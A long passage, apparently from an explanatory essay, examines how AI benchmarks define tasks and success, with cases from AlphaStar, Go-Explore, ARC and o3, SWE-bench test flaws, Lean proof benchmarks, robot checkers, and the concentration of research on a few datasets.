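The effect of the camera is harder to judge. DeepMind trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as people do, and MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. One reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news report on a StarCraft site, suggested that a fairer headline would be 10-0 without the camera and 0-1 with it. But the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the programs that had beaten MaNa. Programs with seven days' training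 but no camera had lost 94% of their practice games against those 14-day programs. MaNa also found a weakness that he could exploit repeatedly. One loss is not enough to tell whether the camera, the shorter training or this weakness mattered most.

### The revised limits

DeepMind consulted professionals and the game's publisher, Blizzard, before testing a new version on Blizzard's public server later in 2019. The table compares the two sets of conditions.

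| | Matches of December 2018 | Online games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the map | One camera view, plus an overview map |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, including camera movements |
| Races and maps | One race, one map | Three races, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players matched by the server, who did not know they faced AlphaStar |
| Result | Ten wins in ten games | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

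Even "action" needed a definition. DeepMind explained in its October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), that one of AlphaStar's actions could count as up to three on the game's own counter.

The new version reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Its best rating was 6,275. Vinyals and colleagues applied the same rating method to TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334. In Blizzard's model, a player's chance of beating an opponent rated d points higher is about Φ(−d/568), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Under this model, the 59-point gap means AlphaStar would win an expected 46% of games against TLO, whom the earlier version had beaten 5-0. Comparing these results doesn't measure the effect of the limits, because TLO did not play his usual professional race in the first match and the new version had to learn more maps and races.

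Vinyals and colleagues did test the limits separately. A version trained only on human games beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time without the camera limit and 87% of the time with it. Cutting the action limit sharply made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but so did raising it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster versions refined small manoeuvres during training instead of learning varied strategies. In these experiments programs played other programs, so the results do not show how much speed helps against a person who can't match it.

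Some differences from human play remained. AlphaStar could select any group of units directly, and it received information that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. TLO considered the new conditions fair, but he had helped set them and was an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches.

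Which limits to set depends on what the match is meant to test. The first matches count as evidence that a program can beat professionals at StarCraft if any means are allowed, but a test of whether it makes better decisions must prevent it from winning by speed. On decision-making, the evidence from 2019 supports a more modest conclusion than the ten wins suggested. An outside expert told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program to date but was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

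### Returning to a saved game

Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms. Researchers use it to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards such as points. The game is hard for such programs because they must make a long series of correct moves before they score anything, not because of speed. Most never got past the first room.

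On 26 November 2018, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced an average score of over 400,000. The previous best average was 11,347. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations it has reached and works as follows:

1. Choose a situation from the archive, if desired favouring promising ones.
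2. Return to it.
3. Explore from there by taking random actions.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If a situation is already there, keep the better route to it.
5. After finding a solution, train a neural network to play well by imitating the best routes, with some randomness added.

One version of Go-Explore checks whether two situations are the same by shrinking the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and comparing the results. The highest-scoring version instead uses knowledge of the game, namely the explorer's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held.

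The controversy was mainly about step 2. A person who wants to retry a difficult jump has to play their way back to it, but Go-Explore loaded a saved copy of the game. It could have replayed its earlier actions instead, because the game was deterministic (the same actions always had the same result), but loading a saved copy let it solve the first level 45 times faster. The training in step 5 also relied on saved copies to start the network near the end of a successful route, and moved the starting point back as the network improved.

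In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, Irpan (2018) objected that Go-Explore had not solved the benchmark he wanted to see solved. He argued that few people mind what assumptions a solution makes for some challenges, such as chess or self-driving. But researchers deliberately withhold information and advantages from programs that play Atari games because they want methods that will work elsewhere, and many real problems have no saved copy to load.

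Irpan also doubted that adding randomness in step 5 would always work. For example, an archer might have to choose between a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. The best plan in still air is to aim for the tiny one. A program that first found its plan in still air would then have to practise hitting the tiny bullseye in unpredictable wind, when it would be better to aim for the wide one.

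### Randomness in training and testing

A less fundamental complaint was about the test. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had already shown that a program could do well at deterministic Atari games by memorising actions. To prevent this, they proposed "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of performing the new one. If a plan requires 20 changes of action at exact moments, the chance of all 20 happening on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

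They tested the idea on the Brute, a program that records past sequences of play and follows the best one so far. They compared it with DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from the screen. The table shows average scores in three of their five games.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
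| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In two of these games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN until the researchers turned on sticky actions, which hardly changed DQN's scores.

Lehman and colleagues had used an older kind of randomness, in which the program does nothing for up to 30 steps at the start. The game is deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues noted that methods like the Brute still perform well. But the previous record in Montezuma's Revenge came from a test with sticky actions.

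In a reply on 3 December, Lehman and colleagues said they had not known the convention was changing. They agreed that the finished network should be able to handle randomness, but questioned whether the training had to include it. If engineers can train a rescue robot in a simulator, they argued, it should not matter that the simulator was deterministic at first, provided the finished robot is reliable. A robot that has to learn in the real world cannot be trained this way. They proposed a separate benchmark for each case.

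They also thought that few people had considered the distinction before. Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions for both training and testing, but many researchers still followed the older convention. Machado and colleagues also described each game as starting from its initial state. People normally used the software that way, so they may not have thought to prohibit starting from saved copies.

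In *First return then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues later tested Go-Explore under stricter rules. The table gives Go-Explore's average scores in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Rules | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copies; idle steps at the start (November 2018) | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Saved copies; sticky actions in step 5 and the test (December 2018) | 33,836 | 281,264 |
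| Saved copies; sticky actions in step 5 and the test (2020) | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| No saved copies; randomness throughout training (2020) | Not reported | 97,728 |

Sticky actions in the test were manageable. The original networks, which had not trained with them, averaged scores of 19,540 and 72,543 for the two versions. After training with sticky actions, the version without game knowledge scored nearly as high as it had under the older rule.

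Giving up saved copies made a bigger difference. In the last row, a neural network had to play its way back to each situation, and it scored about one-eighteenth of the best result with saved copies. That score was still eight times the previous record with sticky actions, 11,618, so Go-Explore's success did not depend entirely on loading saved games. But this version used game knowledge, and Ecoffet and colleagues reported no comparable score from the screen alone.

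Besides their stated rules, the rows differ in their time limits. The 2018 team extended the limit to see how far its networks could go, while the 2020 team kept the software's default of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed that limit, one network frequently scored over 40 million, so its score in the table partly reflects the time limit.

By the time the Go-Explore work appeared in *Nature*, the team was applying the sticky-actions rule to others' work. Ecoffet (2021) noted that a rival program had matched human performance across the Atari games, but under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions", and left results obtained that way out of the comparisons with earlier work.

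### The price of an ARC score

In both games, people had taken the crucial limit for granted. Human StarCraft players have one screen and two hands, and Atari players start at the beginning of the game. Nobody had needed a rule about either until a program did something different. The ARC Prize organisers, by contrast, set a computing limit in advance but had difficulty deciding what a score meant when a system exceeded it.

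The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With enough computing power, a program could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying enormous numbers of possible rules and keeping those that fit the examples. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, the ARC competition limits computing to prevent this.

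ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's new o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of semi-private puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit. With 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5%. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, also gives the results for 400 public puzzles.

| Computing used | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles | Cost for the public puzzles |
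|---|---|---|---|
| Lower setting | 75.7% | 82.8% | $6,677 |
| About 172 times as much | 87.5% | 91.5% | Not disclosed |

The extra computing roughly halved the mistakes on both sets. At the lower setting, each public puzzle cost about $17. If the price had risen in proportion to the computing, the higher setting would have cost about $2,900 per puzzle, or $1.15 million for all 400. Reporting only o3's score of 87.5% leaves out both the amount of computing and its cost.

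Kowatek reports that extra computing could not have brought earlier models up to o3's level, and that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 5% of the puzzles in 2024. The best score before o3, 53%, came from a system that combined a language model with a search through candidate programs. o3's result therefore came from a better method as well as more computing.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested. Buyers could not assume that it would achieve either score, however much they spent.

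### Should the task include a cost limit?

One reason to include a resource limit is that the problem may change without one, as in Choi's chess example. If ARC is meant to test whether a program can work out a new rule from a few examples, a program that succeeds by trying every possibility has solved a different problem. A contest also needs a common budget, or the richest entrant may win by spending more.

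A limit in dollars is an unreliable way to exclude brute force, however, because prices change. If the price of running a given program fell tenfold each year, a run that costs 172 times the limit today would meet it in a little over two years, although the program would perform the same search and be just as much brute force as before. Entrants who spend the full $10,000 could do 100 times as much computing after two years, so the contest would gradually become a different one even if nobody changed the rules.

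Organisers could instead limit the number of calculations or candidate answers. Such a limit stays the same as computing gets cheaper, but these numbers are hard to compare between different kinds of programs, and a company may not disclose them.

Another option is to design puzzles for which brute force is less useful. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported that combinations of existing methods could already solve more than 81% of the first ARC puzzles. The organisers were preparing a second version, on which they thought o3 might score below 30% even with a large budget. This December 2024 forecast was only about o3 and does not indicate how well later models do.

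A task should include a cost limit when the intended use imposes one. If a company can spend only ten cents on each customer's question, a system that costs $17 per answer does not solve its problem, however accurate it is. If prices fall enough to make the system affordable, the company can test it again and correctly get a different result.

ARC has no such customer, and its dollar limit is mainly there to keep the contest fair and discourage brute force. Contest organisers can set a budget for each round and lower it as computing becomes cheaper. To show what a model can do, it is more useful to report scores at several budgets, with the computing used, the price and the date for each. Readers can then apply whatever limit suits their purpose, including one nobody had considered at the time of the test. The o3 report partly did this by giving two scores and the ratio of computing between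 them, but it left out the second price, so readers could not tell how far the higher-scoring run exceeded the $10,000 limit.

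## Deciding when a task counts as done

Each ARC puzzle has a known answer, so a program can check a solution by comparing two grids. Few practical tasks are so easy to check. A bug may have many acceptable fixes, and nobody can list them all in advance, so the test for success has to work on solutions its writer never thought of.

A success check can accept wrong solutions, reject right ones, or do both. Let s be the share of a system's solutions that are right, α the share of wrong solutions that the check accepts, and β the share of right solutions that it rejects. The reported score is

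s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α.

Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and the check accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones. Then 54 right solutions and 8 wrong ones pass, for a reported score of 62. This is close to the true score only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Under the same check, a perfect system would score 90 and a system that got everything wrong would score 20. Rankings can also change if the check accepts one system's wrong solutions more often than another's.

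### From "fix this issue" to "pass these tests"

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether AI systems can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in the language Python. Each task began as an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature. A developer then resolved it with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers review and merge into the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how an issue becomes a task:

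1. The system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair.
2. The benchmark keeps the tests from the developer's pull request hidden. (A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result.)
3. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. They check that the fault is gone.
4. Other tests pass on both versions. They check that the repair has not broken anything else.
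5. The system submits its changes, called a patch, and the issue counts as resolved if every test passes.

The procedure takes little compute and gives the same result each time. But the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix and didn't expect anyone to use them to judge a different one.

### Right repairs that fail

In one task from the scikit-learn project, a user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to retire the setting and display a warning. The hidden test requires the exact text of that warning, so a patch that made the setting work would fail. The developers settled the wording in a discussion that the AI system cannot see.

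OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. By this standard, 38.3% of the issues were underspecified and 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

Using the worst of three ratings removes some sound tasks. If each developer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, the rule would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this to be more confident about the rest. After the screening, the score of its GPT-4o model rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

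The screening missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One issue asks a diagram tool to show the types of variables. The tests load a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
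- In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the issue did not mention. One pull request had fixed three issues, and the task description included only one of them.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the set was flawed. Its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed".

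Unstated requirements also give an advantage to systems that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around that time. An equally capable model with no memory of the project would probably have failed.

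### Wrong repairs that pass

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point has none. An AI tool called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The patch passed the tests, but it would also let SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. The developers had instead corrected the check.

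Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for such cases among three tools' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each passing patch with the developer's, and these tests found differences in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches.

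A differing patch may still be correct, because a vague issue may allow both behaviours. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a more aggressive method. They added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests missed, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. Yu and colleagues consider the rejected patches incorrect, but stricter tests can also reject valid alternatives, especially when the issue is vague, so some of the drop could come from rejecting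 correct repairs.

OpenAI had recommended replacing the Verified set with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The faults included tests that were too strict, tests that accepted incomplete repairs, and misleading descriptions.

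The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only about 70%, so at least about ten points of the best score came from broken tasks. The system may have passed those with an incomplete repair, or by guessing or remembering a requirement that the description left out.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A maintainer wants a patch to behave correctly, but also to come with documentation and tests, follow the project's style, and be easy for the next developer to read. Passing SWE-bench's tests is therefore a proxy for being fit to merge, much as the cost of care was a proxy for need.

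In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four patches, compared with an average of 1.3 hours per task for the original developers to do the 18 tasks from scratch.

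For a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

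The models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, which made the comparison stricter than normal review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it more lenient. METR suggests that better instructions might solve many of the style problems, so the result concerns how to interpret a benchmark score and does not set a limit on what the models can do.

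In the same study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid one on only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's findings about correct repairs that fail tests may arise because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid solution, while METR counted failed patches that were valid. A patch can be wrong even on a task with unfair tests. The sample is also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

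### Exact proofs of the wrong statement

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement in the file is true, but the kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the problem people had in mind.

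*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks and sorts their faults into three categories by where each fault enters and what would fix it.

| Category | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the Lean statement does not match the problem | The problem asks for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version omits the second part | Easier than intended |
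| Fidelity | Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0 | Meaning changes without any error message |
| Evaluation: the software accepts something that is not a proof | A bug in versions before 4.20.0 let one command report success without a checked theorem | A failed attempt counts as solved |
| Maintenance: the benchmark ages, or its source was wrong | Several versions of the miniF2F benchmark exist, and papers often don't say which they used | Scores are not comparable |

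Some statements are wrong before anyone translates them. One benchmark gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. This formula is wrong because the source swapped x and u. The pair x = 0, y = 1 satisfies the equation, but the formula would then make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which it is not.

Automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings on 10,318 problems, and a computer could prove that 398 of these were real faults. The totals are not error rates, because the problems include up to seven versions of the same benchmark and many of the warnings are harmless. The proven faults are also unevenly spread, with 141 in FormalMath's 5,560 problems and 208 in ProverBench's 325. Of the ProverBench faults, 199 involved axioms, which Lean accepts as true without proof. If a benchmark enters a problem as an axiom, a system can "prove" the problem by citing that axiom.

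Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how the faults affect scores. They corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, the faulty statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could produce a plausible score by accident.

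Mismatches of meaning are harder to find automatically. On 92 problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real, so people still have to compare the Lean statement with the original problem.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean.

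The problem starts with some whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The powers of all these numbers go into a single list. The task is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different entries in that list.

The answer depends heavily on whether the powers start at d⁰, which is 1. If they do, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. A known result, Brown's criterion, says that every positive whole number is such a sum if the list starts with 1 and no entry is more than 1 larger than the total of all earlier entries. The list passes this test for a simple reason. Let a be any entry above 1. For each d, the powers below a are 1, d, d² and so on up to some dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least a. Their total is

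(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (a − 1)/(d − 1).

Summing this over all the chosen numbers gives at least a − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So a is at most 1 more than the total of the earlier entries, which completes the proof.

In the harder version, the powers start at d or higher and the chosen numbers have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. Numbers such as 5, 6 and 15 are not sums of different entries. The short argument above does not address whether such gaps always end, which is a much harder question.

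Erdős and his co-authors asked the harder version in 1996, and Erdős alone asked the easier one in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key condition. Bloom was more cautious in Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. He thought that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly but called this speculation. He also confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, which Erdős did ask.

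Technically correct answers often miss the intended question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that attempted 700 of Bloom's open problems in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians graded 200 of its most promising answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. In most of the other 50, the agent had misread a technical term that has more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website gives the intended meanings, but the researchers had not included them in the agent's input.

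The website had copied the statement of problem 75 accurately, but the mistake was in Erdős's own paper. Feng and colleagues learned this only by consulting outside experts.

People can also correct a problem statement after a proof exposes a flaw in it. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first AI proof settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether that version was the intended one. Participants on the website's forum then agreed on how to state the problem, and AI systems proved that version too in January 2026.

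### Robots, and agents that do nothing

A robot benchmark can define the same task in three places: the instruction given to the robot, the training demonstrations that show how to do the task, and the checker that tests whether the robot has succeeded. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that these definitions often conflict.

Some methods speed up a robot's control model by approximating its calculations. This should not make it more skilful, yet on some simulated tasks the faster versions succeeded more often than the original. To investigate, Chen and colleagues traced the movements of the objects, compared them with what the checkers accepted, and extended the search to seven benchmarks. They found 22 bugs. Because they started from suspicious results, we cannot use the count to work out what share of all tasks is faulty.

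| Task | Instruction | Demonstration | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Shoe | Put the shoe on the mat | Toe points left | Rejects a shoe pointing right |
| Handover Block | Grab the red block with the left arm | Left arm passes the block to the right arm, which puts it on a pad | Block must be on the pad and the right gripper open |
| Select Painting | Grasp a painting | Robot presses a button | Accepts the button press |

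In the Place Shoe task, the original model succeeded 65% of the time and a faster version 68%. Once the checker accepted shoes pointing either way, the original scored 74% and the faster version 69%. The faster version had more often pointed the shoe the way the demonstrations did, although nobody had asked for that direction.

Other bugs were in the task setup, before the robot moved. In one benchmark, the instruction was to turn on a stove, but the success check required the stove to be off. In another, the instruction was to put away the remaining objects on a table when there were none. In a third, RoboTwin, two runs with the same settings could receive different instructions, so a comparison between models might not test them on the same task.

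In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, the robot may have to carry an object from one counter to another. The software sometimes chose the same counter as both the start and the destination, so the task counted as done before the robot moved.

A null baseline that takes no action would expose this kind of fault immediately, and it is useful for evaluating software agents too. Suppose a benchmark for airline customer service checks only whether the booking database ends up in the right state, and the agent should refuse 30 of 100 requests. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged and scores 30%. Those 30 tasks may be sensible, but the checker should also confirm that the agent told the customer why it refused. Until it does, readers need to see the 30% baseline next to every other score.

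### Seven criteria for a good task

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) sets out criteria that draw on experience reviewing hundreds of tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. The last column of the table applies these criteria to tasks described so far.

| Criterion | Requirement | A task that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A program can almost always tell right solutions from wrong ones | The SymPy issue, whose tests passed a wrong repair |
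| Well-specified | The description says completely what a correct outcome is | Handover Block |
| Solvable | The author supplies a solution or a convincing argument that one exists | The Lean statements that nobody could prove |
| Difficult | The task is hard for a good reason | The scikit-learn issue, hard because of a warning's hidden wording |
| Realistic and valuable | Somebody is paid to do this work | An ARC puzzle |
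| Outcome-verified | The check grades the result and not the method | The diagram tool, whose tests require a function name |
| Robust | The task behaves the same over time and on any suitable machine | RoboTwin's changing instructions |

For the second criterion, Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each read the description and write a checker. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one checker should pass the other. Place Shoe would fail this test, because one expert might require the toe to point left and the other would have no reason to.

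To check what makes a task hard, the author can add the disputed piece of information to the description and run the agents again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was mostly measuring whether the agent knew that one fact.

The rule about grading outcomes is more debatable. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a robot must pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. One robot knocked the bottle off the table, and it rolled into the area the checker accepted. They call this a false success and added a condition on the gripper's position. Bercovich would allow a condition on the method only to prevent cheating. Someone who wants a tidy table may not care how the bottle got there, but a researcher who wants to measure grasping does. Whoever writes the task statement has to specify whether the benchmark is for tidying or grasping.

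### What automatic checking leaves out

Bercovich tells reviewers to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". This keeps scores reliable but excludes a lot of work that people pay for. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) estimates how much programming work is excluded. It classifies the messages that software engineers sent to coding agents in 4,782 sessions with JetBrains programming tools, focusing on sessions with at least three messages. Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but only about 45% of the engineers' messages. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change, or review work.

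These figures come from one company's users, and the three language models that the researchers compared as classifiers agreed on only 76.1% of the labels, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain. Some of the missing work can be checked. Slinko and colleagues wrote questions about how a project's code behaves and backed the reference answers with programs that confirm them. They consider it unclear how planning and code review could be checked automatically.

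The omission may also affect what AI systems become good at. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. METR pointed out in 2025 that models might therefore improve faster at tasks that have such checks than at tasks that don't. If so, benchmarks that use only automatic checks would overstate how useful the models are.

The alternative is to pay people to judge whether a task is done, but this is slow and expensive, and the judges will not always agree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted.

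Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a way to check answers that takes less of people's time. One AI model answers a question and others look for mistakes. A critic has to identify a specific mistake, such as a step that doesn't follow, or give a counterexample. A panel of models judges each claim, and people decide if the panel is not unanimous. The answer counts as correct unless a claim against it is upheld. Critics can also object that the question itself is ambiguous or contradictory. If that objection succeeds, the question is dropped and doesn't count for or against any model.

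Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models, and the resulting scores agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks. A person can check one disputed step of a long proof without following all of it. But an answer that survives criticism may still contain a mistake that every critic missed. The method also works only when someone can point to an error, so it would be little help in deciding whether a game has become more fun.

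## How a flawed definition spreads through a field and is replaced

In vulnerability detection, 88% of the surveyed papers gave their models a single function as input, although software engineers already knew that a function's safety can depend on its callers. A definition can become that common without each research team deciding that it is right, because once a few papers have used a dataset, later researchers have practical reasons to use it too.

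### From one dataset to a field's problem

The process usually goes something like this:

1. A team needs data for a paper. It chooses a version of the task that is cheap to label and easy to score, and releases the dataset.
2. Other teams want to show that their methods work better. They can compare scores directly only on the same data, so they use the same dataset.
3. Somebody publishes software that loads the data and computes the score. Using a different dataset now means extra work.
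4. Reviewers ask for scores on the dataset they know, and a paper without them becomes harder to publish.
5. Companies and researchers in other areas start to treat the scores as a measure of the task itself.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes most of these steps and what the field gains from them. Well-funded laboratories pay to collect and label the data, so others can take part more cheaply, and a shared score makes it easy to agree which method did better. But after the first step, nobody has to compare the dataset with the intended problem. As Liao and colleagues point out, everyone who later builds models for the benchmark inherits any mismatch.

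Researchers also have an incentive to compete on established datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers claiming state-of-the-art results in their abstracts often exceeded 30% at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025.

A dataset can make a doubtful question look answerable. Paullada and colleagues cite a 2020 competition in which systems had to rank students by IQ scores and school grades, using only short texts the students had written in German. By setting the task, the organisers implied that the texts contained enough information to do this. A system that beats a simple baseline seems to confirm this, but it may have used a shortcut. An audit of another model, trained to predict people's sexuality from photographs of their faces, found that it was detecting stereotypical choices in grooming and self-expression.

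Criticism often comes too late to stop a definition from spreading. *Position* (2025), a proposal for a conference track for refutations and critiques, points out that machine learning conferences have no official process for correcting flawed papers they have published, so disputes move to places where nobody impartial can settle them.

### How few datasets carry the results

Koch and colleagues measured this concentration using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used. For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. If a task has n datasets, researchers have used dataset i in xᵢ papers, and x̄ is the average of these counts, then

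G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

which they multiply by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this value if one accounted for 70% of the use and the others for 10% each. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

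Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. The table gives medians over the tasks in each group.

| | All tasks | Computer vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of datasets made for another task | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
| Share of available datasets made for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |

Most tasks had more datasets made for them than borrowed from other tasks, but researchers used those less, so a shortage of datasets does not explain the borrowing. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their systems on data collected for that purpose. Building better datasets may therefore achieve little unless researchers also have a reason to switch to them.

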